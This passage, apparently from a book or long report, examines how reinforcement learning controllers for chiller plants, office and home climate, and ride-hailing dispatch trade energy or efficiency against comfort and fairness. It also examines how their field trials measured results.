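t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature reading, and the other symbols are measurements or values the managers chose. The formula appears to set a limit that varies with the reading o₁. ASHRAE (2017), the engineering society behind a widely used American energy standard, gives an example schedule in which the chilled water temperature is 52°F when it is 50°F outdoors and falls steadily to 42°F when it is 59°F or warmer. With those numbers in the formula, the limit is 3°F above the schedule, so it would be 50°F when it is 54.5°F outdoors and 45°F when it is 59°F or warmer. The last value, h₃, caps the limit in cold weather.

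Ranking the constraints is another way to avoid setting a weight for each. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, puts the hard constraints in an order that experts chose. The controller gets a large penalty until it meets each of them, and power consumption comes last. An expert may find it easier to say which violation is worse than how much worse. But the design still needs weights for its soft constraints, which discourage frequent switching and running more chillers than necessary.

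Unlike a penalty on every extra degree, a limit gives BCOOLER no reason to leave the occupants a margin. If the limit is 45°F, BCOOLER treats water at 44.9°F as no worse for them than water at 43°F, and the warmer water often saves energy. A facility manager who sets the limit at the edge of what is tolerable, expecting the plant to stay well inside it, may find that the plant now runs at the limit.

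### From 100,000 candidates to one action

BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes, and has one minute to do it.

1. The software generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that obey every action limit. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
2. Ten neural networks each predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 constrained readings.
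3. For each reading, the software takes the average of the ten predictions and adds their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. (For a lower limit, it subtracts the standard deviation.) It discards any combination for which the result breaks a limit.
4. It does the same sum for power and picks the remaining combination with the lowest total.

Without the action limits, a coarse search with four values for each continuous setting would produce about 10 million combinations, roughly a hundred times as many as with them.

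The table shows an invented example with three combinations and one limit, a maximum water temperature of 45°F.

| Combination | Predicted temperature | With uncertainty | Predicted power | With uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | 45.2°F | 280 ± 5 kW | 285 kW | Rejected |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.5°F | 44.7°F | 300 ± 10 kW | 310 kW | Chosen |
| C | 43.8 ± 0.4°F | 44.2°F | 296 ± 20 kW | 316 kW | Kept, not chosen |

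A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit, but the software rejects it because 44.6 + 0.6 is more than 45. B and C both pass. C has lower predicted power than B, but the networks' predictions for C vary more, so the software chooses B.

The protection this margin gives depends on whether the networks' disagreement reflects their real error. If it did, and the errors followed a normal distribution, B would still have about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 45°F. But the ten networks have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. If the data misrepresent the plant, all ten can make the same wrong prediction, and the margin will be too small.

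BCOOLER explores in 5 per cent of its decisions, or about 14 a day. It still discards combinations that may break a limit, but it subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted power instead of adding it. In the example, C's score becomes 276 kW and B's 290 kW, so C is the more likely choice. The plant may use more energy for a few minutes, but the result improves later predictions.

Exploration creates another tradeoff, between saving energy now and saving it later. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, several of whom also worked on BCOOLER, report in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that developers have to negotiate the exploration schedule with the facility, which often wants the controller to start saving energy sooner. The facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the conventional controller within a few weeks, although each day of control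 produced only about 300 examples.

The networks' targets use a fixed period instead of discounting later rewards, partly because facility managers found a fixed period easier to understand. But with a 15-minute period, the networks cannot account for anything that happens after those 15 minutes.

This was a serious problem when choosing how many chillers to run. To limit wear, a chiller was allowed to switch on and off at most once every two hours, so turning one off required a forecast of demand for the next two hours. The team wrote rules for this decision and let the networks choose the other settings. The team also kept BCOOLER from controlling the order in which the chillers took turns, because balancing their running hours takes weeks. Engineers therefore still decided most of the trade-off between saving energy and limiting wear on the chillers.

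### How the team measured the savings

At each site, control of the plant alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, the controller that ran the plant one Monday did not run it the next. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the two hours after each handover, since the outgoing controller could still be affecting the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group.

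This kind of comparison was missing on the motorway in Tennessee. The baseline was also reasonably strong, because engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the sites for the trial. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant. That is plausible, but tuning the old controller alone might achieve part of that larger saving, as with traffic signals.

Luo and colleagues don't say which site had the 9 per cent figure and which had the 13. Rawat assigns 9 per cent to the university and 13 per cent to the mixed-use complex, following the order in which the sites appear in the paper.

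BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. It saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, but still did better than the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues suggest that a plant near full capacity leaves little to optimise because it needs all its chillers and towers.

Because of this pattern, the averages may not apply to a full year. Both trials took place mainly between the hot and cool seasons. One ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August. The team saw the varied weather as a reason to expect similar results all year, but a building with a long, hot summer would spend more time in the conditions where BCOOLER saved least.

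The averaging method could also affect the result. Luo and colleagues weighted the difference in each group by the time the plant spent in it, but didn't specify whether the difference was in kilowatts or per cent. Suppose a plant spends half its time using 100 kW, where the new controller saves 20 per cent, and half using 400 kW, where it saves 5 per cent. The controller saves 20 kW in both conditions, or 8 per cent of the total energy, but averaging the percentages by time gives 12.5 per cent.

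In one trial, the cumulative saving rose over the weeks. BCOOLER may have improved as it collected more data, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and the weather cooled in autumn, which suited BCOOLER. The trials were too short to separate these explanations.

The savings also cover only the chiller plant. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows that trials in a few rooms can exaggerate savings by ignoring the extra work done by equipment in neighbouring rooms. A trial on a plant that supplies the whole building avoids most of that error. However, if warmer water made the air less cold, fans elsewhere in the building might have to move more of it, and neither the reward nor the results included their electricity. The reward also left out the water that the cooling towers evaporated.

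Some of the savings came from the condenser water setpoint, which Trane's rules kept fixed. BCOOLER varied it and chose a lower one on average, so the cooling towers used more power, but the chillers saved more than that. Among hours with similar weather and load that Luo and colleagues compared, total power was lower when the setpoint was lower.

Rawat regards the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Trane has since moved into AI control with other technology. Trane Technologies (2025) launched AI Control, which it says can reduce heating and cooling costs by up to 25 per cent. Trane Technologies (2026) announced an experimental system based on model predictive control and reported savings of up to 19 per cent in early tests, with field trials still to come. Neither announcement mentions BCOOLER or RL. Users of the experimental system can adjust the weights on aims such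 as total energy use and the cost of peak demand, so they will have to choose some of the values that the BCOOLER team avoided choosing.

### Limits that conflicted or could not hold

Luo and colleagues chart how often each of the 24 observation limits held during one of the trials. BCOOLER stayed within the limits most of the time. They call its rate comparable to that of Trane's rules, which also violated some limits, and conclude from this that occupants were as comfortable as before. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on readings that the managers chose as stand-ins for comfort. The violation rate also doesn't show how far a reading went past its limit or which tenants were affected.

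Some violations occurred because the team had set a few limits so tightly that neither controller could stay within them, and the team had to revise those limits with Trane. Without the conventional controller for comparison, the team might have blamed the learned one. If the conventional controller breaks a limit while the building is running normally, the limit is probably stricter than the manager intended.

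Other limits contradicted each other, so in some five-minute periods BCOOLER had no candidate actions left after filtering. In a hypothetical example, one limit keeps a chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F and another lets the setpoint change by no more than 1°F at a time. Each limit is sensible, but if the setpoint is 44°F when BCOOLER takes over, no action satisfies both. Such conflicts were hard to find in advance because there were 59 action limits, and some used values that managers had picked for their own plant.

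An empty list is easy to notice and has a safe outcome, because control goes back to Trane's rules. Limits that remove only the best actions are harder to detect, because BCOOLER keeps running with the remaining actions and saves less energy. The team found such limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of Trane's rules. Several times, Trane's rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the limits.

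The objective was therefore still changing while the trials ran. This seems unavoidable if managers can recognise bad situations but cannot describe all of them beforehand. However, the revisions described in the paper mostly loosened limits, as one would expect from this method of checking, because a limit that is too tight produces an empty list, a violation or a missed saving. A limit that is too loose or missing produces none of these, and might be noticed only when a tenant complained.

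### Networks that ignored their own actions

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER had to learn from operating records. At first these came from periods when Trane's rules controlled the plants, and those rules always give the same settings in the same conditions. If the rules always run two pumps on a warm afternoon, the records cannot show how much power one pump would have used.

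The early networks predicted energy use quite accurately from the weather and the load, but their predictions often didn't depend on the proposed action at all. Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal this fault because the action hardly varied in the records. Such a network is useless for control, because it predicts the same power for every combination and so gives no basis for choosing between them. If its prediction of a constrained reading doesn't depend on the action either, it predicts that all 100,000 combinations will meet that limit or that none will.

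To detect the problem, the team changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction changed as expected. They drew a few dozen such relationships from experts and past data. In mild weather, for instance, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons but less than one at 800 tons. A network that predicted the same power for one chiller and two had failed to learn this. The average error on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version.

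Three changes helped the networks learn the effects of actions. The team reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, gave different predictions different inputs, and trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own days in control, although Trane's rules had produced about ten times as much. Choosing the inputs this way sometimes made the networks less accurate overall, but the team accepted that to better predict what an action would do.

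### A 47°F setting under a 45°F limit

Sensors also caused trouble. Temperature sensors drift over months, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. The team also found missing data, sensors stuck at one value and physically implausible readings. Some sensors used different units from their limits. For example, a maximum of 45 meant for Fahrenheit would never take effect on a sensor that reported Celsius. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found others only when it watched BCOOLER closely or after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

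In one case, BCOOLER learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. Each chiller reaches its setpoint using a sensor that measures the water leaving it, while a master sensor in the common supply pipe determines whether the water is within the 45°F (7.2°C) limit. The two should nearly agree, but the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master, so a setpoint of 45°F gave a master reading of only 43°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading up to the 45°F limit.

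Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that BCOOLER discovered. Whether it was an improvement depends on which sensor was right, and they do not say which one was.

| Accurate sensor | True temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True temperature at a 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 43°F | 45°F |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F |
| Neither, each wrong by 1°F | 44°F | 46°F |

If the master sensor was accurate, BCOOLER corrected a real error and stopped the plant from making water colder than requested. If the chiller's sensor was accurate, the water was 2°F too warm and met the target only according to the master sensor. The master reading is the same in all three cases, 43°F at the lower setpoint and 45°F at the higher one. BCOOLER's networks learn to predict that reading, so it would have made the same choice each time.

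The effect of a sensor error also depends on how the limit was chosen. A manager may have settled on 45°F after years of watching the master sensor and finding that nobody complained below that reading. If the sensor was off by the same amount throughout, the limit already allows for the error, and holding the reading at 45°F maintains the conditions the manager intended. If the limit came from a design document, or if the sensor has drifted since the limit was set, holding the reading at 45°F no longer provides the intended protection.

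Conventional practice is to report such a disagreement. CopperTree Analytics' *Chilled Water System* describes a fault-detection rule, based on an ASHRAE guideline, that by default reports a sensor as out of calibration if the chiller and common supply temperatures differ by more than 1°C for over two hours a day. A gap of 2°F is 1.1°C, just over that threshold. A technician with an accurate thermometer could then identify the faulty sensor. A plant can run this check alongside a learned controller, and has more reason to, because a controller that works around the fault also removes the signs that would prompt someone to look for it.

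Calibrating the chiller's sensor would also have helped the baseline. If the master sensor was accurate and Trane's rules were using the 45°F setpoint, they were wasting energy by cooling the water to 43°F, and part of BCOOLER's saving came from a fault that a technician could have repaired. After the repair, however, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, and BCOOLER might exceed the limit until its networks had learned the new relationship.

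Two degrees would probably have done the occupants little harm. ASHRAE explains that warmer chilled water hardly affects humidity as long as the coils can still cool the air to its intended temperature. If a coil's valve is fully open and the air is still too warm, the water needs to be colder. ASHRAE's standard therefore requires most plants that adjust the water temperature to base the adjustment on valve position. A limit based on valve position would also have protected the occupants whichever water sensor was wrong, because valve position reflects whether the building is getting enough cooling.

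Such errors can matter more at other plants. Yang, Lin and Zhang simulated a plant that combines chillers with free cooling in *Fault impact analysis and prioritization for chilled water plants*. A chilled-water sensor that read 2°C too high made almost no difference to energy use when the plant relied on free cooling alone, but increased it substantially when the chillers also ran. Supply-air temperature sensors that read too low caused severe safety problems in both modes because the plant then provided too little cooling.

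### The switch

Trane's rules controlled each plant by default and served as the fallback. BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator of the building management system switched on AI control.

| What happens | Who or what ends AI control |
|---|---|
| A reading breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount | The software, automatically |
| BCOOLER produces no action, because of a bug or conflicting limits | The software, automatically |
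| The developers or Trane are uncomfortable with a recommendation | Either of them, manually |

After a manual exit, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume, so the developers could stop their controller but not restart it on their own. This restriction was useful because the developers had the most to gain from a long run of results, while Trane had to answer to the customer. The paper is less clear about whether someone at Trane also had to flip the switch after an automatic exit.

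An observation can exceed its limit by up to the tolerated amount without consequence, but beyond that BCOOLER loses control of the plant. This loss of control resembles the penalty that the team could not elicit, but it isn't part of the reward. BCOOLER chooses the action with the lowest predicted power among those it expects to be safe, and does not become more cautious as it gets closer to losing control.

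Luo and colleagues mention only their own team and Trane as able to intervene manually. A clinic manager who found the rooms too humid would presumably have had to complain to the facility manager, who would have contacted Trane. With decisions every five minutes, dozens of recommendations could have taken effect before anyone intervened.

The paper does not report how often AI control ended early, what usually caused it, or how the savings calculation treats the rest of those days. If AI control tended to end early in difficult conditions, leaving out the hours that followed would make BCOOLER's results look better than an owner should expect from running it all year.

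## Heating and cooling occupied rooms: comfort against energy

The chiller-plant controller handled occupants' comfort by limiting water temperatures and other plant readings. A controller that sets room temperature affects people more directly, and they can respond by changing the thermostat, opening a window or complaining. People who share a room may also disagree about the temperature. If one prefers 21°C and another prefers 24°C, no setting can give both what they prefer.

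Office occupants have little financial reason to put up with a warmer room in summer, because the owner usually pays for the energy. In a house, the occupants often pay, but the person who pays the bill may not be the one who feels cold.

### One office in Dübendorf

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an RL policy in a 23-square-metre office in Switzerland in the summer of 2023. Cold-water pipes in the ceiling cool the office, which one or two people normally use. Every five minutes, the policy chose how far to open the valve that feeds the pipes. It had to keep the room between 22 and 24°C from 7am to 9pm, Monday to Saturday. Mitsubishi Electric paid for part of the study.

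The reward was:

r = −θ(2.1E + D²)

E is the cooling energy in kilowatt-hours, and D is how many degrees the room is outside the band. D is set to zero outside working hours, so the discomfort of someone working on a Sunday does not affect the reward. The factor θ scales the whole reward to keep training stable, without changing the balance between energy and comfort.

With a weight of 2.1, a single five-minute reading 1°C outside the band carries the same penalty as 0.48 kWh of cooling, which the ceiling would take 48 minutes to deliver at its full power of 600 W. Because D is squared, a reading 2°C outside carries four times the penalty, equivalent to more than three hours of full cooling. A reading 0.3°C outside carries slightly less penalty than five minutes of full cooling.

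Silvestri and colleagues fixed this weight in advance, following earlier studies. They considered it suitable for an office but noted that a hospital might need stricter comfort requirements. An automated search tuned other settings, such as the learning rate and neural network size. From the 30 policies it trained, they chose the one closest to an ideal point that combined the lowest energy use with the smallest temperature violations. This choice involved a second trade-off, because the distance combined kilowatt-hours with degrees and so depended on the units. Counting violations in degree-hours instead of adding up five-minute readings would divide them by 12 and give energy more influence. They do not mention any rescaling to prevent this.

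The researchers trained the policies on a simplified thermal model of the office, fitted to two weeks of data from the previous summer. In tests on other days, the model's typical error was about 0.6°C, which is large for a band only 2°C wide. It also missed temperature peaks in the late afternoon, probably because it had no data on heat from lights and appliances.

In the real office, the baseline was a rule-based program that cooled the room before people arrived. It ran for only six days, from 24 to 29 June. One RL policy ran from 1 to 19 July, and a retrained one ran from 23 July to 21 August. Between the two RL runs, the building's water supply became 1°C colder, which raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 W.

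| Policy | Temperature violations, compared with rules | Cooling delivered, compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| First, 600 W | −69% | −9% |
| Second, 750 W | −68% | Higher |

The abstract summarises this as 68 per cent better temperature control with no increase in energy use. The first policy gives the fairer comparison, because it had the same cooling power as the rules. However, the baseline covers only a week, and Silvestri and colleagues also discarded days on which the connection to the building failed for 2.5 hours or more. They adjusted the remaining days for weather with a simple ratio. The adjustment doubles the violations on a day with average outdoor temperature and half the average sunshine, so one cloudy day in June could noticeably change the baseline. The chiller-plant trials avoided most of this problem by switching controllers every day for three months.

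During three hot days in August, the policy kept the office close to 24°C, the top of the band, though the temperature rose about half a degree above that towards evening. On one of those days, the occupants opened the door to a cooler adjoining room. The temperature dropped sharply and the policy closed the valve. Silvestri and colleagues judge comfort only by temperature and report no survey of the occupants.

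### A year in Grenoble

*Experimental insights on CIRLEM* (Hosseini, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer trial, in which occupants could change the settings and answer surveys. It ran from April 2023 to March 2024 in six offices, a laboratory and a classroom of a university building in Grenoble, as part of COLLECTiEF, an EU-funded project on flexible energy use in buildings.

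Every 15 minutes, the RL controller, CIRLEM, could change the temperature setpoint in each room. In every room but the laboratory, it could also change the CO₂ setpoint, which regulates ventilation. Its first reward function was:

R = w₁C + w₂E

The comfort term, C, is 1 when the room is within its comfort band and, for these rooms, 0.5 when it is outside. The energy term, E, depends on how much energy use has changed since the previous step. The two terms normally have equal weight, but when energy use rises above the 90th percentile for the season, the comfort weight falls to 15 per cent and the energy weight rises to 85 per cent.

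If a new setting cut energy use from 10 units to 8 but took a room outside its band, E would improve by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and C would fall by 0.5. This example reverses the printed formula for E, which rewards higher consumption, presumably because of a sign error. With equal weights, the controller would gain 0.125 for energy and lose 0.25 for comfort, so on that step alone it would do better to keep the room comfortable. With weights of 15% for comfort and 85% for energy, it would gain about 0.21 and lose 0.075, so it would do better to save energy. Energy use tends to be highest in very hot or cold weather, so comfort has the least weight when people may need heating or cooling most.

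The reward has no term for air quality, even though the controller could reduce ventilation. The software that connected CIRLEM to the building limited the setpoints, which may have kept the air fresh, but the paper reports no CO₂ results.

The trial's main result is an 18 per cent energy saving. Hosseini and colleagues had no second set of rooms for comparison, so they trained a neural network on past energy use and weather to predict what the rooms would have used without CIRLEM. Comparing the trial year with earlier years, after adjusting for weather, gave much smaller savings.

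| | Metered use | Saving against prediction | Weather-adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 4.3 MWh | 32% | 7% below summer 2022 |
| Heating | 6.7 MWh | 5% | Almost none |

July accounts for about 1,670 of the 2,326 kWh saved over the year. The rooms used 1,400 kWh for cooling that month, while the network had predicted 3,070. But the network was weakest at predicting cooling, explaining 65 per cent of the variation in energy use, below the 75 per cent that an ASHRAE guideline recommends.

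CIRLEM was also in contact with the building for only 59 per cent of the year, because of bugs, communication failures and software changes. The longest interruption was between November and January. Even so, energy use in December was 560 kWh below the prediction, a larger difference than the 339 kWh for the whole heating season. Some of the apparent saving therefore probably comes from errors in the prediction.

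Comfort seems to have declined only slightly. Estimated dissatisfaction in five of the offices mostly followed the same monthly pattern as before the trial, and the survey answers broadly matched the estimates. But indoor temperatures followed outdoor temperatures more closely than before, so some of the energy saving may have come from letting rooms get warmer in summer and cooler in winter.

### What a changed thermostat means

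Each room in Grenoble had a screen where occupants could change the settings, but CIRLEM replaced their choice at its next 15-minute step. It used their choice as the starting point for the new setpoint, so if someone turned the temperature up from 20 to 22°C, CIRLEM would adjust from 22°C.

The reward, however, was based on the setpoint CIRLEM had chosen before the person intervened. The designers did this to keep a clear link between the controller's actions and their results, but CIRLEM therefore got no penalty for a setting that somebody had immediately rejected. Hosseini and colleagues are developing a reward that uses occupants' changes to the setpoint as a measure of satisfaction. They list the effect of these interventions among the subjects of their study but don't report how many there were.

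A controller that learned from overrides would have to interpret them. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) points out that researchers in different fields explain the same override differently. A control engineer may see a prediction error, while a comfort researcher may see a person who is too hot or cold. Others may see an attempt to correct unexplained automation, a dispute over who controls the heating, or an attempt to save money. If a tenant turns the heating down to 17°C to reduce the bill, a controller that treats this as a comfort preference will learn that the tenant likes a cold room.

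In a shared office, the latest setting shows only what the last person to change it wanted. A lack of overrides is also hard to interpret. People whose changes disappear within 15 minutes may stop making them, and the data would look the same as if they were satisfied.

Asking occupants directly could help, but only if they keep answering. Silvestri and colleagues describe an earlier three-month office trial that collected occupants' feedback through a smartphone app and cut heating demand by about 18 per cent, but few people used the app. Occupants could also explain what is wrong in their own words. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) describes a system that passes such requests to an RL model, but its developers have not yet connected it to live sensors.

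### A month in an occupied house

Home trials have been shorter. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found only 43 days of peer-reviewed RL field tests in homes before their own. A single trial in Dübendorf accounted for 30 of those days and reported energy savings of 26 to 32 per cent without any loss of comfort.

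Mulayim and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning (RL) controller and a model predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump. The RL policy first learned from the house's past data, without a simulator, and was meant to minimise temperature deviations, total energy use and peak demand.

| Controller | Energy saving | 95% confidence interval | Comfort |
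|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 20.9% | 2.6 to 38.3% | Three reports of discomfort |
| Model predictive control | 18.1% | 4.4 to 30.9% | Acceptable |

The savings are relative to a constant thermostat setting and adjusted for weather. The intervals overlap so much that the trial cannot show which controller saved more. The RL policy also kept the house cooler, which saves energy under any controller. When it is 0°C outside, for example, lowering the indoor temperature from 21 to 20°C cuts heat loss by about 5 per cent. One of the three reports came soon after the policy took over, while it was still adapting to the house, and the other two came midway through the month.

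RL's advantage was that it took less work to set up. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing either controller in another house would take about four days, plus two days of control work for RL or five for predictive control. This difference could matter more to a heating company than a small difference in savings, but the occupants would still have to live with the RL controller while it adapts.

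One way to avoid that is to test without people. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) used an office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with heated mannequins at six desks, and added CO₂ to imitate breathing. The RL controller ran for nine days and the conventional one for 22. The RL controller kept conditions comfortable in some situations but not in others. A test like this can reveal such failures without making anyone uncomfortable, but it can't show how occupants would adjust the thermostat or whether they would disagree about the temperature.

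### Which discomfort counts

These trials measure discomfort in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. An office that is 3°C outside its comfort band for one hour does worse on maximum deviation than an office that is 0.5°C outside for six hours, but better on total time outside the band.

| Measure | 3°C for 1 hour | 0.5°C for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours outside the band | 1 | 6 |
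| Degree-hours outside the band | 3 | 3 |
| Squared degrees × hours | 9 | 1.5 |

Suppose one office is 3 °C outside its comfort band for one hour, and a second is 0.5 °C outside for six hours. The two are equal in degree-hours. The comfort term in Grenoble's first reward falls by the same amount however far the room is outside its band, so it works much like a count of hours outside the band, by which the second office is six times worse. The Dübendorf reward squares the deviation, which makes the first office six times worse.

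In Grenoble, the estimated dissatisfaction came from a formula that compares the room's temperature with an ideal, which rises with recent outdoor temperatures. About 4.5 per cent of people are likely to be dissatisfied at the ideal, 10 per cent at 2°C away from it, and 15 per cent at 3°C. The ideal is 20.9°C when the recent outdoor average is 10°C and 25.2°C when it is 24°C, so a controller can save energy by cooling less in summer.

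The standard behind this model limits its use to naturally ventilated buildings. Hosseini and colleagues argue that it suits their mechanically heated and cooled rooms because occupants could open windows and change their clothes. They also used the formula in CIRLEM's second reward function, so for part of the trial the controller optimised the same index they used to judge its effect on comfort. The surveys are a more independent check, although people answered them unevenly over the year.

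An average across rooms can hide discomfort. If a sunny office is 26°C and a shaded one is 20°C, their average of 23°C is in the middle of the Dübendorf band, although both rooms are 2°C outside it. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* therefore argues that controllers in real buildings must ensure comfort in each zone separately.

Room-by-room results help only if they include every room. The monthly results from Grenoble cover five offices used by professors and researchers. Hosseini and colleagues chart comfort in every room of the trial for only two weeks, one in July and one in March. In the July week, three of the five offices were warmer because they got more sun.

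Even within one room, someone has to decide how to combine people's preferences. *Rethinking Comfort Profiles in Adaptive Building Energy Management Systems* treats this as a separate problem from collecting the preferences or adding them to an RL controller. If one person in an office likes 21°C and the other likes 24°C, the temperature could be set to the midpoint, 22.5°C. But if the second person becomes unwell when cold, a fairer rule might give that person's preference more weight.

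The energy needed to improve comfort also depends on how comfortable a building already is. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested two RL algorithms and model predictive control on a simulated house in Brussels, each with twelve different weights on comfort. As the weight increased, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold. At the largest weight, energy use differed by at most 2 per cent between the three methods, while replacing the weighted penalty with a hard limit changed it by 7 to 33 per cent.

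Readers can therefore learn little about a controller from its energy savings unless the researchers also report how comfortable the rooms were. Much of the difference between two trials could come from the weight each controller's reward gives to comfort relative to energy. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial and error.

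### Who should have the last word

Well before these trials, researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, asked people how much control they wanted to give up. In *Should it be automatic*, a 2013 study, interviewees compared four levels of automation for indoor temperature, peak electricity demand and home energy production. The interviews revealed a great deal of mistrust, and the study concludes that full automation is unsuitable for systems that strongly affect indoor comfort. It adds that designers should account for differences between users, some of whom may be happy to leave the heating to a machine.

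*Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, a more recent VTT study by Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025), reviews how developers have tested RL in practice. Commercial AI products for buildings already exist, but the review found few real-world RL tests and a lack of long-term studies. Most tests covered only heating or only cooling, so they could not show how RL would affect a whole building. The review also found no systematic ethical analysis of these controllers.

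The division of responsibility between technology providers and building owners is also unsettled. It was one of the main questions in *Digitalisation in the Built Environment* (2025), a set of interviews with partners of a Swedish research centre. If an RL controller leaves an office at 27°C, the provider might blame the comfort band the owner chose, and the owner might blame the controller.

A contract could settle part of this by stating how long the controller must wait before changing an occupant's setting. In Grenoble, CIRLEM's designers set this limit at 15 minutes while the controller was running, to prevent wasted energy.

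## Ride-hailing dispatch: riders, drivers and the platform

A ride-hailing platform gives drivers different trips and riders different waits, so some people can be worse off even when the average improves. The platform takes a share of the fares, so it also has its own interest in how many trips take place.

### Why the nearest driver can be the wrong one

Dispatch means deciding which free driver should collect which rider. Every few seconds, the software gathers the open requests and available drivers into a batch, scores every plausible pair, and looks for the set of pairs with the highest total score. Each driver can take at most one rider from the batch. Engineers influence the matches by choosing how to calculate the scores.

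In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) give an example from Lyft, the American ride-hailing company where they worked. The table shows how long each driver would take to reach each rider.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Rider 1, who asks at 6:00 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Rider 2, who asks at 6:01 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

If the software immediately sends Driver B, the nearest driver, to Rider 1, Driver A must travel 10 minutes to Rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. The opposite assignment takes 8 minutes in total, because Rider 1 waits 1 minute longer but Rider 2 waits 5 minutes less.

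The software can find the better assignment only if it receives Rider 2's request in time. Holding Rider 1's request until 6:01 instead of matching it immediately would double that rider's total wait to four minutes. Lyft can also swap drivers after matching them, which avoids some of this delay.

Pickup times say nothing about where the driver ends up afterwards. A *value function* fills this gap by estimating how much a driver in a given place at a given time will go on to earn. Lyft scores a trip by how much it adds to those expected earnings:

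score = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of cancellation, V(s) is the value of the driver's current position, and V(s′) is the value of the destination. The factor γᵈ discounts the destination's value according to the trip's length, d.

Suppose two drivers are equally close to a rider who will pay $12 for a trip to a district worth $20 in later earnings. One driver is in a busy district worth $30, and the other is in a quiet district worth $15. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the score is 12 + 20 − 30 = 2 for the driver in the busy district and 12 + 20 − 15 = 17 for the driver in the quiet one. The software sends the driver from the quiet district and keeps the other free for the next request nearby.

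These values matter most when some drivers or riders in a batch must go unmatched. If the software matches two drivers with two riders, both drivers leave their positions and both destinations gain a driver, whichever way it pairs them. The total value is then almost the same for either pairing, so the choice depends on travel times and the risk of cancellation.

### How Lyft learns what a position is worth

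Lyft treats each driver as following the same decision process. The reward is the money from a trip, or zero while the driver waits. After each match, the software updates its estimates much as Crites and Barto's lift controller did, by moving the old estimate for the driver's position part of the way towards the fare plus the estimate for the destination:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, an average driver who starts in Oakland at 7am goes on to earn $225. Suppose the next driver there gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. The total of $245 is $20 above the old estimate, so with α = 0.1 and no discounting, the Oakland estimate rises by $2 to $227. While a driver waits, the estimate for that position falls slightly every four seconds.

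Lyft's dispatch system updates its learned values as trips happen, whereas earlier systems learned them from historical data and then kept them fixed for perhaps a week. In Miami, Lyft's values rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when requests increased and drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later.

Many combinations of place, time and vehicle type have too few trips for a reliable estimate. Lyft therefore builds each value from factors that several combinations share, such as map squares and periods of the day. A neural network could also do this, but Azagirre and colleagues considered one too opaque for such a critical system.

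Their paper describes the reward as the driver's earnings in one place and as the trip fare in others. If the company always keeps the same percentage of the fare, trips rank in the same order by either measure. If the percentage varies from trip to trip, a controller that maximises fares could choose trips that pay drivers less.

### When both halves of a test share the drivers

Technology companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. This fails for dispatch because both halves draw on the same drivers. Suppose 12 riders make requests when ten drivers are free, and the company assigns six riders to each algorithm. If the new algorithm matches drivers faster, it may serve all six of its riders and leave four drivers for the other six. The new algorithm would appear 50 per cent better, although ten riders would also have got a trip if the company had used only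 the old one.

This interference can also hide a real gain. Lyft expected its algorithm to spread drivers better across a city, which would help riders in both halves of the experiment.

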